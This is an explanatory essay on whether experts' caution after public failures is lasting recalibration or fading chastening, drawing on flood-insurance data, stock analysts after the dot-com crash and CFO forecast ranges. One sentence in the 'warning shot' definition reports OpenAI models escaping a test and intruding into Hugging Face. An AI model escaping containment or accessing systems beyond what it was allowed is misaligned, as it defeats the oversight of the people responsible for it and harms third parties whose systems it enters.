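# How long experts stay corrected after a visible failure

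## What it means for experts to stay corrected

Experts whose forecasts or safeguards fail in public usually become more careful. Analysts lower their forecasts after a crash, and engineers add inspections after an accident. Psychologists, economists and students of organisations have studied how long this caution lasts and whether judgment improves in the meantime, mostly in separate literatures on risk perception, overconfidence, learning from rare events and organisational memory. Caution can fade, as it did when stock analysts returned to optimism after the dot-com crash. This now matters in artificial intelligence, where some people expect a frightening incident to make developers careful and others doubt that the care would last.

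Recalibration and chastening can look the same in the first months after a failure. Recalibration is a lasting change that makes an expert's estimates match outcomes better. Chastening is a shift towards caution that fades or does not improve accuracy. Suppose an inspector passes a bridge that later cracks, and from then on fails one bridge in five instead of one in twenty. She has recalibrated if the extra bridges she fails are the weak ones. If she picks them no better than chance, drivers put up with the closures for little extra safety. She has then only been chastened, even if she stays this strict until she retires, so duration alone does not distinguish the two.

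### Bias, calibration and decay time

A bias is a steady error in one direction. Analysts who forecast 10% earnings growth, year after year, for companies that grow by 6% have a bias of four percentage points. (Psychologists use "cognitive bias" to mean a mental tendency that distorts decisions, which can cause such errors.) Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches results. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on 70% of the days they give a 70% chance of rain.

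An expert can be free of bias and still have poor calibration. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1981), in *The Effects of Gender and Instructions on Calibration*, explained the idea to volunteers with two invented people, Paul and Baruch, who each answer 100 questions and get 72 right. Paul is right on 60% of the answers he gives a 60% chance, on 90% of those he gives 90%, and so on up to certainty. Baruch is right on only 16 of the 20 answers he calls certain, yet on 18 of the 30 he regards as pure guesses. Each man's stated probabilities average 72%, the same as his score, so neither is biased overall. Baruch's overconfidence when he is certain cancels his underconfidence when he guesses. Similarly, an expert might lose a bias after a failure and still not know which of her judgments to trust.

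Only six of the 71 volunteers in the experiment were "pretty well calibrated" over 200 general-knowledge questions, and all but five were at least somewhat overconfident. About half received three pages of instructions on calibration, which made no difference. The volunteers had answered an advertisement in a student newspaper, and the questions were trivia, so the result does not carry over directly to professionals. Weather forecasters, for instance, did well in the early studies that Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips reviewed in *Calibration of Probabilities*. They also find out the next day whether it rained, and few other experts can count on such quick feedback.

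*Bias, Information, Noise*, which draws on four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, separates improvements in accuracy into less bias, less noise (random scatter in judgment), and more valid information. A forecaster who lowers every estimate after a failure changes only the bias. This helps where her earlier estimates were too high but otherwise makes them worse, and it doesn't improve her ability to tell dangerous cases from harmless ones.

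Decay time is how long the changed judgment or behaviour takes to return to its earlier level. One of the cleaner measurements, of ordinary homeowners, comes from *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2013), which tracked flood insurance across the United States from 1980 to 2007. After a large flood, the share of insured homeowners in the flooded communities peaked at 9% above its baseline, then declined steadily. After nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish the effect from zero, so the decay time was roughly nine years.

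A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI event, short of catastrophe, that could persuade people that greater danger is real. For example, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) applies the term to the July 2026 intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI models that had escaped a test. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* traces the phrase in AI safety writing to a 2019 article by Paul Christiano, and distinguishes a broad sense (any AI-caused event that inspires concern) from a narrow one that requires something like mass death. The research group AI Impacts lists a definition that requires a global catastrophe, and separates it from a "fire alarm", which creates common knowledge that the time to act has come. Several of these definitions require the event to cause alarm, so an event that everybody dismissed would not qualify. That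 makes it hard to study whether such events change minds, so the definition used here requires only that an event could persuade people.

### Where a lesson is kept

A lesson can last as a person's belief, a person's habit, an organisation's routine, or a binding rule. Suppose a valve sticks at a plant and floods a room. The engineer on duty now believes such valves fail more often than she had thought, and she gets into the habit of tapping the gauge whenever she walks past. The plant adds the valve to its routine Monday inspection, and the regulator makes a rule that every plant of that type must fit a second valve.

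Beliefs and habits can fade at very different speeds after a failure. The belief that a failure could recur is easily lost, since each month without one counts as evidence against it. Habits may outlast the belief that started them, though researchers know little about how long deliberately taught habits of thought last. In *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) found only 12 studies of training against cognitive biases that retested people after two weeks or more. Most of these studies found that training by computer game still worked at the later test, typically after eight to twelve weeks. The reviewers still judged the evidence insufficient to show that such training substantially improves real-life decisions, and twelve weeks is short compared with the years that matter after a crash.

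Routines are sturdier because they do not depend on the individuals who carry them out and can survive considerable turnover, as Levitt and March (1988) observed in *Organizational Learning*, a review of how organisations learn. But newcomers learn the routine without its history. A new hire at a plant might inspect a valve without ever having heard of the flood that led to the inspection. The inspection continues, but a manager looking for savings can easily cut it because nobody remembers what it is for. Levitt and March also describe how routines get lost when too many new members arrive at once, when new members bring the norms of another profession, or when head office has little control over a distant site. Organisations also find it hard to retrieve routines they seldom use, such as drills for rare disasters.

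A binding rule lasts until someone repeals it or stops enforcing it. American law nominally requires flood insurance on new buildings in the flood plain that carry federally backed loans, but Gallagher mentions in passing that the authorities do not widely enforce it. So the engineer may stop worrying within a year while the inspections continue for twenty, or the staff may sign the sheet without looking at the valve even though the rule still stands. Neither an opinion survey nor a reading of the rulebook would reveal both situations.

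A lesson can be deliberately moved from people's beliefs into a contract. Homeowners decide about flood insurance every year, so the decision depends on their current beliefs. Gallagher discusses multi-year or automatically renewing contracts, which would lock in the higher level of coverage just after a flood. However, most homeowners pay 30 to 40% more than the actuarial rate, and some who buy after a flood may be overreacting, in which case the contract would lock in the overreaction too.

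### How much one failure should teach

Some fading is rational. How much depends on what the expert knew before the failure, and Bayesian statistics, the mathematics of revising probabilities as evidence arrives, supplies a benchmark. In the simplest model the expert's belief about a failure rate is a Beta distribution with two parameters, α and β, which work like a tally of the failures and the uneventful trials already behind her. Her estimate is α/(α + β). After t further trials with S failures among them, it becomes

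(α + S) / (α + β + t).

Gallagher applies the same formula to floods, with a year as the trial.

An expert who puts the failure rate at 1% on evidence worth 100 trials has a Beta(1, 99) belief. One failure moves her estimate to 2/101, or about 2%. A colleague who also puts it at 1%, but on evidence worth 10,000 trials, has a Beta(100, 9,900) belief. The same failure moves his estimate to 101/10,001, which is still about 1%.

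| Uneventful trials since the failure | Estimate, evidence worth 100 trials | Estimate, evidence worth 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98% | 1.010% |
| 10 | 1.80% | 1.009% |
| 33 | 1.49% | 1.007% |
| 99 | 1.00% | 1.000% |

Both are back at 1% after 99 uneventful trials, because one failure in 100 trials is the rate they expected to begin with. The failure should double her estimate but hardly change his. If he panics, he is wrong from the first day, and a quick return to his old view is an improvement. Her typical error would be to return to her old estimate too soon. After ten quiet trials, for example, her estimate should still be 1.8%, not 1%.

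The benchmark is measured in trials rather than calendar time. A team that makes one launch a year needs about a century to complete 99 uneventful trials. A loan officer who approves forty loans a day completes them on the third day, assuming, unrealistically, that bad loans default immediately. Interpreting a decay time of five years therefore requires knowing how many chances to fail those years contained.

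The model also assumes that the failure rate is fixed and that every failure counts equally, and real failures break these assumptions. If investigators trace an accident to a flaw that every unit shares, that accident should count for far more than one failure. Once engineers repair the flaw, the estimate can properly fall even without new failure-free trials. A fast-changing technology is harder to handle because old trials, both failures and successes, become weaker evidence about the present. The record behind the 1% therefore shrinks, and the next failure should count for more.

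### Why people overshoot and then forget

Gallagher tested whether homeowners behaved as the benchmark requires. Most American communities have decades of flood records, so one more flood adds little information, and a homeowner who used the whole record would react mildly and return to their old behavior slowly. Homeowners actually reacted more strongly and returned sooner. A version of the benchmark that discounts older years fitted their behavior better. It multiplies each year's evidence by a factor below one for every year that has since passed. With an illustrative factor of 0.9, even a very long record counts for no more than ten years of undiscounted evidence, so a new flood still adds a good deal of information.

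The availability heuristic would produce much the same pattern. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, gave this name to judging how frequent or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It often works, since common things are generally easier to recall. But other influences, especially how vivid or recent an example is, also affect recall and bias the judgment in a predictable direction. Just after a disaster, the example comes to mind easily and the risk feels large. As the memory fades, the risk feels smaller, whether or not enough uneventful trials have passed to justify the change.

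Television coverage offers a partial test of the availability explanation. Local stations carried more than three times as many flood stories when a large flood hit their market. Homeowners in the same market who were not flooded increased their insurance by about a third as much as the flooded communities did, and they reacted just as strongly when the flooded county had a flood history unlike their own. The news made floods easier to picture but gave viewers little information about their own river. Gallagher considers these results consistent with availability but does not claim to have isolated it from other kinds of incomplete learning.

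People may also ignore what they already know about how common something is. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman asked subjects how likely it was that a short personal description belonged to an engineer and not a lawyer. They told one group that 70% of the people in the pool were engineers, and the other group that 30% were. The odds given by the first group should have been 5.44 times higher, but the two groups gave essentially the same answers. An expert who treats a recent accident the same way will ignore the thousands of trials that went well.

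Neither finding always holds. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Dynamics in Risk Taking with a Low-Probability Hazard*, subjects faced the same small risk repeatedly. Inertia and personal experience of an outcome influenced their choices, but on average they gave their experience about as much weight as Bayesian inference requires. Field results also differ, even within a single storm. Petkov and Ortega (2025), in *Learning from experience*, found that a rise in flood insurance disappeared after three years inside the official flood zone but persisted just outside it. A plausible explanation is that people outside the zone had more to learn from the flood, because the official map had not marked them as at risk.

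### Three traps in measuring durability

A group can lose a lesson even if no member forgets it, because members leave and newcomers replace them. Gallagher's data count insurance policies by community, so they don't show which policies were dropped because the holder moved away. At the average migration rate of 5.5% a year, roughly four in ten residents would be newcomers nine years after a flood. A simulation in which people knew only about floods that happened while they lived in the community could reproduce the spike and decline in insurance without any forgetting. Consistent with this, insurance fell back faster in growing communities than in shrinking ones. The same problem arises in professions with high turnover, and the remedy is to follow named individuals where records permit.

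Incentives often change at the same time as beliefs, which makes their effects hard to separate. Flood insurance is a good case because its price does not depend on whether a home has flooded, and rates hardly changed in real terms over the period. Conditions are rarely this simple for experts. After a scandal, an employer may rewrite the bonus scheme, and lawyers may read every forecast before it is released. Levitt and March point out that disputes over responsibility and liability make it harder to draw clear lessons from rare, damaging events. Forecasts may become more cautious under such pressure only because optimism has become riskier for the forecaster, and they may become optimistic again when the pressure lifts, without any change in private opinion.

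The last trap is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. An analyst's worst year usually combines poor judgment with bad luck, and the bad luck is unlikely to repeat the following year. Her errors will probably shrink even if she has learned nothing. Similarly, patients seek treatment when their symptoms are at their worst, so even a useless treatment will seem to work, as *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology studies* explains. Professionals make this mistake too. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, report that even researchers with sophisticated training in statistics think they understand simple linear regression better than they do. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recommends using either a control group or data from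 periods when nobody intervened. When a crash hits every analyst at once, there is no control group, so their later errors have to be compared with how their errors rose and fell in the years before the crash.

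## Stock analysts after the dot-com crash

Sell-side analysts at brokerages and investment banks publish research on companies for investors. They forecast each company's earnings per share and rate its stock, usually as a buy, a hold or a sell. Databases store each forecast and rating with its date and a code for the analyst, so economists can check them years later against what happened. Few experts who failed in public have left such a complete record. In the late 1990s analysts recommended nearly every stock and rarely rated one a sell. Share prices began to collapse in 2000, and in the summer of 2001 Congress held hearings titled "Analyzing the Analysts".

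### Why optimism paid

A bank that manages a company's share offering earns a fee from the company, and executives are unlikely to hire a bank whose analyst tells investors to sell. The bank's brokers also earn commissions when clients trade. A buy rating can interest any client, while a sell rating mostly concerns those who already own the stock. Before 2002, banks could tie analysts' pay to both kinds of revenue. Analysts who wanted a better job also had a reason to be optimistic. *Conflicts of Interest and Analyst Behavior* (Hovakimian and Saenyasiri, 2010) reviews earlier research which found that optimistic analysts at low-status brokerages were more likely to move up to better ones.

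Analysts' optimism has other causes that would remain even if their employers gained nothing from it. Analysts may flatter executives to get information. They tend to take on stocks they like and drop those they dislike, which makes published opinions more favorable than private ones. They may also overreact to good news and underreact to bad, a bias that a rule about pay would not correct.

Professional investors discounted analysts' ratings. They bought stocks rated "strong buy" but sold those rated "buy", while small investors bought both, according to a 2007 study by Malmendier and Shanthikumar cited by Hovakimian and Saenyasiri.

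Analysts could therefore be biased in two ways. They could favour their own bank's clients over comparable companies, or they could be too optimistic about all companies. An analyst could stop doing one but still do the other.

### The fall in buy ratings and the new rules

Buy ratings peaked at 74% of all recommendations in mid-2000, when sell ratings made up 2%. By the end of June 2003, buys had fallen to 42% and sells had risen to 17%. These figures come from Barber, Lehavy, McNichols and Trueman, who analysed 438,000 recommendations by 463 banks and brokerages on more than 12,000 companies from 1996 to mid-2003. The University of Michigan's *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better* (2004) summarises their work.

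Buys fell gradually for two years, from 74% of ratings to about 60%, as the market fell. In the second half of 2002 they dropped from 60% to 45%, and sells rose from 5% to 14%. During that half-year a new rule, NASD Rule 2711, began to require every research report to print the percentage of the broker's ratings that were buys, holds and sells. Lehavy thought the economy and the falling market explained part of the decline, and that the rule had "also played an important role". Of the 32 percentage points that buys lost, 15 were lost in the half-year when the rule took effect. Even those 15 cannot all be credited to the rule, because the stock market also fell steeply in 2002, as LeCompte points out in *Aggregate Analyst Sentiment in the Long Run*. Throughout the period analysts were most bullish when prices were high and least bullish when they were low.

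On 9 July 2002, NASD, then the self-regulatory body of American brokerages, adopted Rule 2711, and the New York Stock Exchange adopted nearly identical rules. Besides requiring disclosure, Rule 2711 barred banks from paying analysts for specific banking deals, limited contact between analysts and bankers, and stopped companies from reviewing research about themselves before publication, except to check facts. It also required analysts to use ratings in their plain meaning, so they could no longer rate a stock "hold" when they meant "sell".

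The federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) introduced Regulation Fair Disclosure (Reg FD) before the scandal over analysts' ratings had fully broken. The rule, which dates from October 2000, requires a company that tells analysts something important to tell everyone else at the same time, so analysts have less reason to flatter executives for access.

The Global Research Analyst Settlement, which regulators announced in December 2002 and finalised in 2003, punished ten large banks for their conflicts of interest and rule violations. The ten paid about $1.4 billion, and two more banks joined in 2004. The banks had to separate research physically from investment banking and give the research department its own lawyers. Each of the ten also accepted a letter detailing its conflicts and violations. According to *Conflicts of Interest, Regulations, and Stock Recommendations* (Madureira,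 2004), the letter stays on the bank's permanent disciplinary record, where regulators can cite it if the bank offends again. The letter therefore remains on file even if every employee who remembers the scandal has left.

### Did the forecasts improve?

Ratings are hard to mark right or wrong, but a company's reported results settle the question for an earnings forecast. Hovakimian and Saenyasiri used about 1.6 million forecasts for 7,315 American companies, covering the fiscal years 1996 to 2006. For each company and each month they averaged the new forecasts and calculated

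bias = 100 × (forecast − actual earnings per share) / share price.

Before Reg FD, analysts overestimated annual earnings by an average of 1.72% of the share price, or 86 cents on a $50 share. The average was 1.97% between Reg FD and the settlement, and 0.41%, or about 20 cents, after the settlement. The median bias for 2004 to 2006 was practically zero, so the remaining average bias came from a minority of large overestimates.

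The yearly averages for companies whose fiscal year ends in December show where the improvement came from. All figures are percentages of the share price.

| Fiscal year | Mean forecast | Mean actual earnings | Mean bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| 1999 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| 2001 | 3.7 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| 2002 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 2003 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 2004 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 0.1 |
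| 2006 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 0.3 |

Analysts' forecasts rose after 2002, but their optimistic bias shrank because earnings rose faster. A recovery in profits can make persistently optimistic analysts look well calibrated for a few years, so the raw drop in bias from 1.97% to 0.41% overstates how much they learned.

When Hovakimian and Saenyasiri controlled for economic growth, for companies with losses or falling earnings, and for the characteristics of analysts and companies, bias after the settlement was still 0.96 points lower than before Reg FD, about three quarters of the raw difference. The table allows a cruder comparison between 1996 and 2006, when actual earnings and economic growth were similar. Mean bias was 1.2% in 1996 and 0.3% in 2006.

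Turnover among analysts doesn't seem to explain the change either. Hovakimian and Saenyasiri got much the same result when they kept only cases in which the same analyst had covered the same company in all three periods, so individual analysts had changed their forecasts.

Analysts had also tended to start with a high forecast and lower it as the earnings announcement approached, often to a level the company could beat. Researchers call this the walk-down. It had practically disappeared from the median forecasts for 2004 to 2006.

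None of this proves that analysts became better at telling one company's prospects from another's. Hovakimian and Saenyasiri note that studies of Reg FD that measured accuracy found either no change or a decline. The earnings data for the years up to 2006 support a real reduction in bias but provide little evidence about skill.

Hovakimian and Saenyasiri attribute the reduction in optimistic bias to the removal of conflicts of interest, since the settlement should not have affected analysts' psychology or their choice of stocks. But the crash just before the settlement could have affected both. Forecasts from the sanctioned banks' analysts were also slightly less biased than other analysts' in all three periods, by less than 0.1% of the share price, and bias fell about equally in both groups. Hovakimian and Saenyasiri suggest that bias fell at other firms because they feared investigation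 too, ambitious analysts no longer needed to impress the big banks with optimism, and most of the new rules covered everyone. These explanations are plausible, but an economic recovery that helped every analyst's forecasts would also produce equal declines.

### What happened to favours for clients

Favouritism was more evident in ratings than in earnings forecasts, perhaps because ratings are never checked against a reported number. Madureira examined ratings of American stocks from July 1995 to December 2003 to see whether brokerages favoured companies whose shares they had underwritten (sold to investors on the company's behalf). Before the new rules, an underwriting relationship raised the odds of an optimistic rating by 50%. If an analyst without such a tie would have been optimistic two times in three, an analyst with one would have been optimistic three times in four. This difference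 largely disappeared after the rules took effect. Kadan, Madureira, Wang and Zach reached the same conclusion in 2009, according to Hovakimian and Saenyasiri.

*NASD Rule 2711 and Changes in Analysts' Independence in Making Stock Recommendations*, which covers 1994 to 2005, found a smaller effect. The link between banking conflicts and ratings weakened by 30 to 45% after the rule, according to a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2010). The study also found that ratings agreed more closely with the value implied by analysts' own earnings forecasts, so an analyst whose forecasts made a stock look expensive was less likely to rate it a buy. This is a better sign of recalibration than the falling share of buys, because it concerns which stocks got good ratings. Evidence that the forecasts themselves had become more accurate would be better still.

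Some of the new pessimism came from relabeling. Before the rules, brokerages rated stocks with poor prospects "hold", and investors treated a hold as bad news. Eight of the ten big banks then adopted new rating scales and moved many of these stocks to "sell". Afterwards their hold ratings no longer depressed share prices, so investors apparently took them as neutral. Madureira found that smaller brokerages still seemed to rate stocks with poor prospects "hold". The big banks had also become twice as likely as the others to give a stock a pessimistic rating, although the two groups had rated stocks almost identically before. The firms that regulators had named and fined therefore changed their ratings the most, but this was not true of their earnings forecasts.

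Technology stocks crashed in Europe too, but regulators there acted later than in the United States, which allows a partial test of whether the crash would have made analysts more cautious without new rules. Boissin, Madureira and Singh (2018) compared how analysts treated newly listed companies under the two regimes. European brokers kept issuing optimistic projections until their own regulators stepped in, so the crash alone did not make them cautious about companies going public. American banks that led offerings in Europe between the American and European reforms behaved there much as they did at home.

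The settlement may even have strengthened one kind of bias. Investment banks could no longer pay for research out of underwriting fees, and they cut research spending by more than 40% from its level in 2000. The number of analysts fell by 15 to 20% on average, and their pay fell by a third or more. Horton, Serafeim and Wu (2017), in *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts*, studied how analysts who cover banks behaved in this tighter job market. Between 1999 and 2006, analysts outside the top firms made relatively optimistic forecasts early in the year for banks with research departments, which could one day hire them. By the end of the year their forecasts for these banks were relatively pessimistic, and so easy for the banks to beat. The same analysts did not do this for banks without research departments.

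Analysts' pattern of early optimism and late pessimism grew stronger after the settlement. Those whose last forecast of the year was pessimistic were more likely to move to a higher-status firm, but only if the forecast concerned a possible employer. An average over the whole year could miss this bias because the early optimism and late pessimism partly cancel. Regulators had cut the link between analysts' pay and their own banks' clients, but analysts' hopes of a job elsewhere mattered more than before.

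### The forecasts for 2008 and after

Most of these studies stop by 2006, only four years after the settlement was announced, so they cannot show how long the correction lasted. A longer but coarser record exists for the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. John Butters, who tracks forecasts at the data company FactSet, compared the combined forecast of earnings per share (EPS) at the start of each year from 2000 to 2024 with the final result in *Are Industry Analysts Overestimating S&P 500 EPS For 2026?* (2025). Forecasts were too high in 17 of the 25 years, and the average overestimate across all 25 was 6.2%.

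Four years account for most of that average. Analysts overestimated earnings by 36% for 2001, 43% for 2008, 29% for 2009 and 27% for 2020. Without those years, the average error is 0.9%. Butters attributes the large errors to events that were hard to foresee, such as the attacks of September 2001 and the pandemic. That explanation is fair for 2020 but less convincing for 2009, since analysts made that forecast at the end of 2008, when the recession and the banking crisis were well under way.

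Analysts never seem to have learned to allow for a bad year, so it would be too simple to say they had forgotten the dot-com crash by 2008. Their forecasts were close in ordinary years, and the four worst years contribute 5.4 of the 6.2 percentage points of average error. Earnings can fall by a third in a recession but seldom beat expectations by as much, so an analyst who always forecasts the most likely outcome will be too high on average. This happens even without a conflict of interest, and a rule that keeps analysts away from bankers wouldn't help. Analysts could deal with the problem by giving a range that extends further below the most likely outcome than above it, though the finance chiefs of large companies have their own trouble with the ranges they give.

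The walk-down seems to have come back, at least in quarterly forecasts. Butters (2026), in *Earnings Insight*, reports that analysts lowered their forecasts for the S&P 500 by an average of 4.2% during each quarter over the past twenty years and 2.5% over the past ten, which implies an average cut of about 5.9% in the older decade. That decade includes the financial crisis, when analysts had good reason to lower their forecasts, so gamesmanship explains only some of the cut. The comparison with Hovakimian and Saenyasiri is also loose, because they studied annual forecasts for a much wider set of companies.

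### Record buy ratings in 2026

Butters (2026) reports in *Where Are Analysts Most Optimistic on Ratings for S&P 500 Companies* that 59.4% of ratings on S&P 500 stocks were buys on 18 June 2026. The only higher month-end figure in a series going back to at least 2010 was 59.5%, in May. Before this run, the record was 57.5%, in February 2022, according to Butters's March edition. On 4 September, the share was 59.2%.

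| Date | Companies covered | Buy | Sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2000 | More than 12,000 | 74% | 2% |
| June 2003 | More than 12,000 | 42% | 17% |
| September 2021 | S&P 500 | 56.9% | 6.2% |
| June 2022 | S&P 500 | 56.9% | 5.4% |
| September 2026 | S&P 500 | 59.2% | 4.9% |

The early figures cover thousands of small companies and the later ones only large ones, so the rise from 42% to 59% may partly reflect the change of sample. Still, sell ratings became much scarcer relative to buys, with fewer than three buys for every sell in 2003 and twelve in 2026. Sells were rare by the late 2010s at the latest, averaging 6.0% of ratings over the five years to September 2021, according to FactSet's *Where Are Analysts Most Optimistic on Ratings for S&P 500 Companies* (2021). Rule 2711 or its successor was in force throughout. The rules may have reduced favouritism, but they did not keep the overall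 mix of ratings where it had been in 2003.

Analysts gave fewer buy ratings after 2000, but they don't do so in every downturn. In June 2022 the S&P 500 was in a bear market and many commentators expected a recession, but 56.9% of ratings were still buys, according to Yahoo Finance's *Analysts Remain 'Unusually Bullish' About S&P 500*.

A high share of buys is still weak evidence of bias. Analysts choose which stocks to cover and tend to drop those they dislike, so honest analysts would also publish more buys than sells. And if most large companies are about to do well, most of them deserve a good rating. In 2026 the companies themselves were unusually confident. For the third quarter, a record 72 of the 116 S&P 500 companies that issued earnings forecasts set them above analysts' expectations. MarketWatch's *Corporate America has never been this upbeat about future profits* (2026) connects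 this record with the boom in artificial intelligence.

Analysts' earnings forecasts for 2026 were too low. In early December 2025 they expected the S&P 500 to earn $309.22 per share in 2026. Butters calculated that the figure would be $290.11 if they were as over-optimistic as usual. By the end of August 2026, with results for the first half of the year almost complete, the forecast had risen to $361.38, about 17% above the original. Applying the historical correction would have moved the forecast in the wrong direction. Price targets, which are analysts' predictions of where a share will trade in a year, have also been too low lately. Butters (2025) reports in *Do Industry Analysts Believe the S&P 500 Will Close Above 8,000* that they were 5.9% too high on average from 2005 to 2024, but too low in five of the six years from 2019 to 2024.

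The share of companies that beat earnings forecasts is often cited as evidence of analysts' caution, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because a company can beat a forecast that analysts lowered shortly before the announcement and still miss the original one. In the second quarter of 2026, 87% of S&P 500 companies beat the forecast. In the third quarter, analysts raised their forecasts instead of lowering them, and in November FactSet reported the smallest earnings surprises since late 2022.

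A better test of bias would compare the later returns of stocks rated "buy" with those of stocks rated "hold", and the ratings of a bank's clients with those of similar companies that are not clients. How often a broker gives "buy" ratings also matters. Barber and his colleagues found that stocks upgraded to "buy" by the brokers that used the rating least outperformed those upgraded by the brokers that used it most by half a percentage point a month. A "buy" from a firm that recommends nearly every stock carries little information, whether the firm is biased or just optimistic.

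### The end of the settlement

A court loosened some of the settlement's restrictions in March 2010. The rest outlasted several of the banks that signed the settlement. In 2025 the remaining firms asked to end them, and the SEC (2025) consented on 5 December. The original terms provided for restrictions to lapse once new rules replaced them, and the SEC pointed to Rule 2241, which the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the successor to NASD, adopted in 2015 to deal with the same conflicts. The SEC also said it believed the change was in the public interest. The court has since approved the change.

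Arthur Levitt, a former chairman of the SEC, objected in the *Wall Street Journal* that the decision might corrupt analysts again. He was mainly concerned about losing the requirement that a chaperone be present for every communication between analysts and bankers, which Rule 2241 does not impose. Robert Cook, FINRA's president, replied in *Time to Move On* that the settlement was always meant to be temporary and bound only a few firms. Rule 2241 covers those firms and more than 250 others. It bars bankers from supervising analysts, reviewing their draft reports or influencing their pay, and it bars analysts from soliciting banking business. Cook adds that regulators have continued to bring cases over tainted research, but none under the settlement.

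Levitt and Cook both cite a 2010 case in which analysts at several banks improperly helped their firms compete for a role in a planned share offering by Toys "R" Us. FINRA fined the firms under its general rules in 2014. Some of them were bound by the settlement, and at least one was not. Levitt treats the case as a warning of what analysts will do without the settlement. Cook answers that the settlement had not stopped the firms it covered. He is defending his own organisation's rule, but the facts support him on this point. The case also shows that, seven years after the settlement, analysts were again helping to win banking business, some of them at banks already penalised for the same offence. FINRA is now reviewing its research rules as part of a wider effort to help companies raise capital more easily.

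## Finance chiefs and political forecasters after a missed forecast

Every quarter, Duke University asks chief financial officers (CFOs) to forecast the return on the S&P 500 over the next year. Many answer again a year later, when they know how their earlier forecast turned out, so researchers can see how individual people respond to a miss. CFOs gain nothing by shading their answers. Stock analysts, however, have reasons to publish forecasts they do not quite believe, so it is hard to separate what they learned after 2000 from what their employers stopped paying for.

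Each executive gives an expected return and two limits, with a 1-in-10 chance that the actual return falls below the lower limit and the same chance that it exceeds the upper one. The range between the limits should therefore contain the actual return 80% of the time. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey examined more than 13,300 answers from June 2001 to March 2011 and found that the ranges contained it only 36.3% of the time. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of actual one-year returns spanned 42.2 points. Executives lowered the bottom limit in turbulent markets, but not by enough, and their ranges missed the actual return most often in those periods. Even in the calmest quarters, the ranges contained only 59% of returns.

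Only 5 to 8% of the executives reply to a typical survey, and they face no penalty for a wrong answer, so some of their apparent overconfidence could be carelessness. But Ben-David and colleagues found that executives who were overconfident about the market were also overconfident about their own companies' projects. Their companies tended to invest more and carry more debt, although the data cannot show that overconfidence was the cause.

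In *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020) followed individual executives through 14,800 forecasts over 12 years. Forecast and actual market returns both averaged 5.0%, so the executives had no overall bias. But their ranges were much too narrow, implying a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 5.5 percentage points when the true figure was 17.1. They needed to widen their ranges in both directions, and becoming gloomier after a bad year would not have helped.

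### What changes after a miss

For 4,643 forecasts, Boutros and colleagues could compare an executive's range with the one the same person gave exactly a year later. Those who missed had given an average range of 12.3 points, and they widened it by 2.0 points, or about 16%. Judging by returns since 1950, the range should have been 40.6 points wide, so they still had about 26 points to go. (The paper's conclusion mentions an adjustment of 7.5 points. That is the gap between people who missed and people who hit, and most of it comes from the second group narrowing their ranges.)

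After a hit, executives narrowed their ranges by an average of 5.6 points, enough to undo the widening from nearly three misses. A calibrated forecaster with an 80% range has four hits for every miss, so her range stays the same width over time only if each miss widens it four times as much as each hit narrows it. At the executives' rates, widening and narrowing cancel out when about 26% of forecasts hit, which is close to their actual hit rate. Without statistical controls the narrowing is smaller, 2.7 points, but the hit rate at which the two cancel out is still only 37%, far below 80%.

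In *Managerial Recalibration*, an early draft, Boutros, Graham and Harvey (2018) concluded that finance chiefs widened their ranges much more after a miss than they narrowed them after a hit. In the 2020 estimates, the narrowing is larger, though the direction of each change is the same. In the draft, they describe the hits as lucky and argue that these feed further overconfidence. "Lucky" is a fair description of most hits, given how narrow the ranges are.

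Some of the widening may be regression to the mean, because an executive who carelessly gives too narrow a range is more likely to miss and will probably give a wider one next time anyway. Boutros and colleagues tested for this by controlling for how far each range had been from the average. Executives who had missed still gave ranges 1.2 points wider than those who had hit, which suggests some real learning, though less than the 7.5-point gap implies.

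After the market rose above their range, the executives also widened the part above their central forecast more than the part below it, and after it fell below their range, they mostly widened the lower part. It is less clear whether they learned more from bad surprises than from good ones. With controls for market volatility, they widened the whole range by 3.5 points after the market fell below it and by 1.1 points after the market rose above it. When Boutros and colleagues compared executives only with others who answered in the same quarter, good surprises had the larger effect (3.0 points) and bad ones had no clear effect. A crash surprises nearly everyone at once, so this second comparison probably misses much of what executives learn from one.

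A person can respond to an error and still become more overconfident. The market's return exceeded one executive's forecast range five times in 2012 and 2013. Each time, the executive raised the bottom of the range but left the top almost unchanged, so the next range was narrower.

About half of the misses led to a wider range the following year. These wider ranges contained the next return 29% of the time, compared with 19% when the executive had not widened the range. The added caution improved calibration, but 29% is still far below the 80% of returns that the ranges were meant to contain.

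### Do long-serving forecasters ever become calibrated?

Executives learned less from each miss as they gained experience with the survey. Those who missed on their first response widened their range by about 3.0 points, but by the ninth response a miss no longer had any effect. Executives who started with the narrowest ranges had the most to learn but adjusted least. Those whose first four ranges averaged under 10 points widened them by only 0.3 points after a later miss, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while those who had started above 20 points widened theirs by 7.4 points.

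Four executives made more than 40 forecasts each. The executive who made the most, 44, began with a range of only 5 points. The running average of this executive's ranges rose to 13 points over the next 17 forecasts and was still about 13 at the end. The other three were even more overconfident. A few people in the survey gave wide ranges, including one whose ranges averaged 34 points. That person's first six ranges on record all contained the return, so the ranges were probably wide from the start.

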